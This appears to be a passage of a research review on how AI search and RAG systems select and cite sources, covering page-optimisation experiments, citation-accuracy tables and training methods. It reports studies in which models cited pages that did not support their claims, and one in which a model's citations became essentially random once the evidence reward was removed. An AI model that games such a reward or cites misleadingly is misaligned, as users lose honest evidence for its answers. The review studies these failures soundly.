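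Neither study supports the usual advice about FAQ blocks, structured data and page speed. All three had little or no effect on citations in Moore and Dunne's data after they accounted for which website each page was on. Before that correction, faster pages had fewer citations in their data but more in Chen and Koudas's. The apparent effect of speed is probably not real, because it changes direction between the two datasets and disappears in both when pages from the same website are compared.

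The larger study is less reliable in other respects. Its text reports a clear effect of page length, but its full results table shows none. It also gives two figures, 45.0% and 38.8%, for the share of variation the complete model explains. Outsiders can't easily resolve these inconsistencies because the company released its code but not its data. The model also predicted poorly, as estimates from the earlier months explained less than 2% of the variation in citations in April 2026.

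Some of that failure may reflect real change in citations over time. Chen and Koudas found that two-week periods ten weeks apart shared only 14% of the within-website variation in ChatGPT's citations and 29% in Gemini's.

### Does rewriting a page help?

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested optimisation advice by rewriting pages with methods such as adding statistics, adding quotations and simplifying the language. They put the rewritten pages in a model's context with competing pages and measured how much earlier the model cited them. With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement, all in product recommendations and none in question answering. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method worked.

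Moving a page to the top of the context helped much more than rewriting it. For retail products, it moved the page's citation in GPT-4o-mini's answers up by an average of 2.77 places, compared with 0.36 for the best rewriting method. For ordinary web questions, the gains were 0.87 and 0.10 places. Part of the gain from moving a page may occur because the model discusses sources in the order they appear in the context. The gains from rewriting also shrank as more of the competing pages used the same method, since one page can move up only if another moves down.

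Liu and Xu (2026), in *Think Before Writing*, had more success writing new pages than editing old ones. They placed an advertisement among five retrieved pages and measured its visibility, the percentage of the answer that cited it, giving more weight to the beginning of the answer. Their system, FeatGEO, adjusts 13 features of a page, such as the amount of statistics and the number of headings. A language model writes a page for each combination of settings, and FeatGEO keeps the combinations that do best.

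| Model that answers | Original advertisement | Best of 11 rewriting methods | New page from FeatGEO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3 | 12.2 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9 | 7.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-plus | 5.2 | 4.3 | 10.2 |

Every rewriting method reduced visibility. A language model had also written the original advertisements, which may have left little to improve. When Liu and Xu tried ten of the methods on pages written by people, average visibility rose slightly, from 18.7 to 19.7.

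Statistics and references to sources contributed most to FeatGEO's gains, but many of the statistics were probably invented. A model had made up the product, and the instructions for writing the advertisements asked for "impressive statistics tied to the brand" and quotations that sounded authentic. The models seem to have rewarded text that looked informative, whether or not it was true.

Some evidence also comes from ChatGPT itself. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), researchers took pages that ChatGPT had found but not cited and rewrote them to fix specific weaknesses. ChatGPT then cited 48% of the rewritten pages, compared with 39% of the originals. The test used 160 questions, so some of this difference could be due to chance.

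All three experiments bypass the search step. Liu and Xu assumed that the engine had already found the page, Puerto and colleagues put it in the model's context, and the third group told ChatGPT to fetch it. A rewrite that helps a page once the model reads it could still make the page harder to find. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this research, lists an experiment in which rewriting pages for the answer step made them do worse in retrieval and reranking.

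### Citations to off-topic pages

No study seems to have measured how often commercial engines cite pages that are off topic for the user's question. The closest is *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the accounting firm PwC had models search the web and write research reports with citations. Another language model then judged whether each cited page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported it. The table shows four of the 14 models.

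| Model | Cited page on the claim's topic (%) | Cited page supports the claim (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7 | 48.5 |

Citing a page on the right topic that doesn't support the claim was much more common than citing a page on the wrong topic. When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17%, while the share on the right topic stayed above 92%.

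The topic scores don't quite measure whether pages were off the report's topic, because the judge compared each page with the claim. If a report on the Forth Bridge strayed into card games and cited a page about them, that page would count as on topic. The judge also read only the first 5,000 characters of each page, so it may have rejected some long pages that covered the topic further down.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found far fewer unsupported claims. They checked 98,020 claims from Google's AI-written summaries against the cited pages and judged 11.0% unsupported, including 7.0% that none of the pages mentioned. Their test is more lenient, because a claim passes if any page cited in the summary supports it. A summary could therefore cite several useless pages and still get a perfect score.

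Users don't seem to penalise irrelevant citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of people's votes on answers from AI models with web search, irrelevant citations were associated with nearly as large an increase in preference as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). The irrelevant group included citations to pages only loosely related to the claim, and citations where the claim subtly changed what the page said.

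## What makes models choose sources by content?

To make models cite better, developers can change which documents the model receives, train the model, or correct its citations after it answers. Citations improve most clearly when training rewards good citations or when a second model repairs them. Changing the documents can also improve answers, but less consistently.

### Filtering documents and rewriting queries

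A filter scores each retrieved document and drops those below a threshold, so which documents it keeps depends on what the score measures. If the score measures topical relevance, the filter keeps the description of the Forth Bridge even though it lacks the date. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the description scores about as high as the page that gives the date.

Many relevant documents lack evidence that directly helps to answer the question. In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) had GPT-4.1 look for such evidence in passages that people had labelled relevant. It found evidence in only 63%, 43% and 19% of these passages in three scientific and medical collections. The true shares are probably higher, because in a check on other passages, two human annotators found evidence in more than 70% of 14 passages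 that GPT-4.1 and two other models had all rejected.

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on their medical experts' strict relevance labels to build a filter that selects for something closer to informativeness. They also rewrote the queries, because filtering can't supply evidence that the search missed. The model answered the question once, and the system searched again using that answer as the query. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on five medical tests, with 32 passages retrieved.

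| Test | No documents | Ordinary RAG | Filter | Rewriting | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 67.2 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| MMLU | 73.8 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 80.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0 | 64.2 | 60.2 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 21.8 |

The largest reported gain, 12 points on MedMCQA, is relative to using no documents, and ordinary RAG accounts for 9.2 of those points. The two remedies helped most on MedQA, where ordinary RAG lowered scores, but did slightly worse than ordinary RAG on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, but nothing on the other three tests, where it already scored 86–93% without documents.

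The filter requires expert labels and a model that reads every passage. Rewriting requires the model to generate an extra answer and run a second search. If the first answer is wrong, the second search may favour documents that agree with it. These tests measured answers, so they don't show whether citations improved.

Giving a model better evidence doesn't necessarily improve its answer. Ghosh and colleagues used a filter to replace passages without direct evidence with lower-ranked passages that contained it. As a control, they removed similar passages at random. Human annotators found evidence in 14 of 15 passages that only the filter had kept, compared with 11 or 12 of 15 that only the control had kept. With the filter, the share of essential facts covered by the answers was 2.9 percentage points higher when Qwen3-30B graded them, but no different when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same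 answers. The test had only 18 topics and the filter improved the evidence only modestly, so a small benefit would be hard to detect.

### Selecting documents that are useful to the model

A filter could instead keep the documents that help a particular model. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) measured informativeness for a single model by counting a passage as useful if the model answered correctly with it but not without it. Llama 3.1 8B answered 36% of Natural Questions correctly without documents, 58% with the top 20 search results, and 76% with only the useful passages from those 20.

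The 76% is a ceiling, because the researchers needed the correct answers to identify the useful passages. A working system has to guess. They tested this with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When four models tried to pick out the passages that were useful to them, their best overall F1 scores were only 50–54%.

The models also did best with passages selected as useful to them and worst with those selected for another model. This probably follows partly from the definition of "useful". If a model can already answer a question correctly, no passage counts as useful to it, so none is selected that could help a model that can't.

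Several systems learn to predict how useful a document will be. *LURE-RAG* (2026) trains a reranker on how much each document improves a model's answer. *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) trains a small model to imitate a larger one's judgements of usefulness and to decide how many passages to keep. Producing the training data takes a lot of compute because a language model has to process many combinations of question and document.

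Such training doesn't always work. Ghosh and colleagues trained a reranker to push down passages with no evidence or only partial evidence, but it didn't reliably outperform a similar reranker trained without that distinction. They also tried choosing among complete search systems by evidence instead of relevance. This raised the answer score by 3 to 6 points, depending on the grader, when the prompt encouraged the model to cover many distinct facts, but made no difference with the standard prompt.

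### Weighting sources by reliability

A document can contain a complete answer that is false. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, address this with RA-RAG, which answers a question separately from each source's documents and then takes a weighted vote. It estimates the weights in advance by cross-checking the sources on a set of questions:

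1. Every source starts with the same weight, and the system takes a vote on each question.
2. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that agree with the vote. Questions it can't answer don't count.
3. The system sets each source's weight to N × reliability − 1, where N is the number of sources, and votes again. It repeats this until the weights settle.

In one example, the question is when season 8 of *Shameless* returned. Two of six sources give November 2018, one gives November 2017, and three give no answer. A simple majority vote picks 2018, which is wrong. A vote weighted by estimated reliability picks 2017, because the two sources for 2018 have reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 and a combined weight of 1.48, while the source for 2017 has a reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34.

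In simulations with invented misinformation, RA-RAG remained accurate when more than four of nine sources were mostly false, while majority voting failed. With 1,000 sources, its accuracy rose from 68.9% to 76.8% when it consulted the four most reliable sources that had relevant information, rather than the four most reliable overall.

The second method used about nine model calls per question. Consulting all 1,000 sources would have taken 1,000 calls and raised accuracy only to 78.0%.

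The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 according to fact-checkers and manual checks. The researchers acknowledge that the method is harder to apply to specialised topics, which have fewer sources to compare. Cross-checking gives higher scores to sources that agree, so websites that copy one another's mistakes could look reliable. If only one source covers a question, RA-RAG chooses its answer however low the source's weight, so it would probably still have used Germain's article about hot dogs.

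### Training on irrelevant documents

Another approach is to leave the documents unchanged and train the model to handle them. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) first tried a filter. Their system answered each question with and without a retrieved passage, and used the answer based on the passage only if a small model judged that the passage supported it. This prevented most of the harm from bad passages but also discarded many good ones. In about half of the wrongly rejected cases the researchers read, the passage did support the answer.

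They then trained Llama 2 13B on about 1,000 questions, each with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage. Before training, random passages lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10 points on average. After training, the model did about as well with random passages as a similar model trained and tested without passages. Compared with training only on top results, this mixture improved accuracy by 3.2 points with random passages but only 0.2 points with top results.

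Harder distractors seem to be better for training. When Amiraz and colleagues trained models on the highly distracting passages they had collected, accuracy was up to 7.5% higher than after training on ordinary search results.

Among the usefulness-based methods, BAR-RAG has some of the strongest results. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reranker*, train one model to select sets of documents and another to answer from them. The selector doesn't look for the most useful documents. It looks for sets that the answering model finds difficult but not impossible, because these provide the best practice. If p is the share of attempts that the answering model gets right with a set, and the target is one half, the main part of the selector's reward is

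reward = 2 × min(p, 1 − p)

A set scores 1 if the model succeeds half the time and 0 if it always or never succeeds. The researchers then train the answering model on the selected sets. After training, they discard the selector and use ordinary search results, so the method adds no computation per question. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions.

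| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary RAG | 26.9 | 29.1 |
| RAG with a relevance reranker | 28.0 | 31.0 |
| Supervised training with retrieved documents | 31.8 | 34.5 |
| BAR-RAG | 39.1 | 40.7 |

Most of this improvement seems to come from training the answering model with difficult documents, and less from selecting documents by their effect on the model. On three of the question sets, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.2% with the full method and 42.2% without the selector's training. With a trained selector but no training of the answering model, it averaged 36.8%, still better than the 32.0% it averaged with a relevance reranker.

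BAR-RAG also rewards citations, but the reward depends only on the number of documents cited, not their content. The answering model earns the full citation reward if it cites a target number of documents and half if it is off by one.

### Rewarding good citations

Penzkofer and Baumann, whose RAGE test found that small models cited many irrelevant documents, used the same test to train two of them. In supervised training, the models learned to imitate 3,201 answers by GPT-3.5, which were short and well cited. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own answers and received the reward

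reward = (citation precision + citation recall) ÷ 2

A penalty for drifting too far from the original model discouraged strange output that would score well under this formula. The table shows results on 250 questions held out of the training data.

| Model and training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Different documents cited | Words per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B, untrained | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 1.88 | 78 |
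| Supervised only | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 1.25 | 19 |
| Reinforcement only | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 2.92 | 142 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 18 |
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 2.17 | 46 |
| Reinforcement only | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.68 | 41 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 16 |

With both kinds of training, LLaMA 2's precision approached the 0.75 of GPT-3.5, a much larger model. Its recall also rose, so the gain in precision did not come only from dropping doubtful citations. Mistral's recall fell, probably because its answers became much shorter and usually cited only one document.

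The reward doesn't depend on the answer's content. Suppose a model writes that the Forth Bridge opened in 1964 and cites the date page and the French page. The answer is wrong, but the model gets the full reward of 1 because it cited both relevant documents and no others. A model that gives the right date and cites only the date page gets 0.75. The reward also doesn't measure whether a cited document influenced the answer. Penzkofer and Baumann warn that better citations could come with worse answers, although they saw no sign of this in their tests.

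Later rewards depend on what the cited documents say. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a language model judges each claim against the documents cited for it and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim that needs a citation but lacks one also gets 0. This would catch the wrong date, but it requires running a judge on every claim during training. *REFACT* (2026) adds a reward for cited content that can answer the question, which should favour the date page over the description. It reports that rewarding only correct answers and the right format gave modest and inconsistent gains.

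*RSAT* (2026) shows that a model's choice of citations can become "essentially random" without such a reward. The paper trains small models to answer questions about tables and cite the cells they rely on. When the researchers removed the part of the reward for evidence quality, Qwen 7B's evidence score fell from 0.977 to 0.117. The model still cited real cells in the correct format, and its answer score rose slightly, from 0.619 to 0.635, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the problem.

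### Correcting citations after the answer

Developers who can't train the answering model can use another model to correct its citations. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, Generate-then-Refine. A trained Mistral 7B model, the refiner, takes as input the question, the documents and one statement from the answer, and outputs the numbers of the documents that the statement should cite. It can add or remove citations but can't change the text.

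To create training data, the researchers tested every combination of documents for each statement, using an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, to find the combinations that supported it. The same entailment model scored the results below. A citation is correct if it supports its statement, alone or in combination with others, and a statement is supported if its citations fully back it up.

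| Model and questions | Correct citations before (%) | After (%) | Supported statements before (%) | After (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, WebGLM-QA | 78.2 | 88.5 | 78.3 | 80.4 |
| GPT-3.5, ASQA | 67.6 | 87.1 | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5, ELI5 | 47.2 | 72.3 | 25.0 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, WebGLM-QA | 69.3 | 86.0 | 74.6 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, ASQA | 67.5 | 84.4 | 68.5 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, ELI5 | 52.9 | 76.9 | 45.1 | 47.5 |

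The refiner was much better at removing bad citations than at finding support for unsupported statements. If no document supports a statement, the refiner cannot give it a good citation. On ELI5, nearly three-quarters of GPT-3.5's scored statements remained unsupported.

These gains are real but probably overstated, because the entailment model provided both the training data and the scores. When Qian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge instead, correct citations on WebGLM-QA rose by 4 to 10 points, compared with 12 to 18 with the entailment model.

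The refiner adds little overhead because it outputs only document numbers, though it has to reread the documents for each statement. It does need training, because the citations got worse when the researchers only prompted general models to do the same job.

### Training for influence

Repair can make a citation correct but not faithful, because the document either influenced the statement or didn't before the refiner saw it. Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a model answers "Berlin" from memory and cites a page about nightlife. The refiner can replace that page with one that names Berlin as the capital, but this would be post-rationalisation by a second model.

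An example from *ProvenAI* (2026) shows that correct citations can differ from the documents that influence an answer. Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, a model correctly answered that both were American and cited only the two right documents out of ten. The researchers then removed the documents one at a time. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the citations.

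To improve faithfulness, training has to take influence into account. *SelfCite* (2025) rewards a model for citing sentences that its statement depends on:

reward = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | all other sentences)

The first term is high if the cited sentences are enough for the model to produce the statement. The second is low if the model can't easily produce it without them. If the context contains both the date page and the French page, citing only the date page scores low, because the French page makes the date likely even without the date page. Citing both scores higher. If the model knows the date from memory, no citation scores high. The method needs no human labels, but it has to recalculate the statement's probability for each set of citations it tries.

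*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to report whether a passage influenced their answer, using comparisons of their answers with and without the passage. On a multiple-choice test, the untrained model attributed its answer to the passage 98% of the time when the passage had influenced it and 65% of the time when it had not. Training lowered these rates to 86–92% and 21–38%, so the models made many fewer false attributions but missed more real ones. A second test had only five to eight cases in which a misleading passage influenced the answer, too few to confirm the result. In both tests, models reported on their use of a passage, which is simpler than choosing citations for each statement in a long answer.
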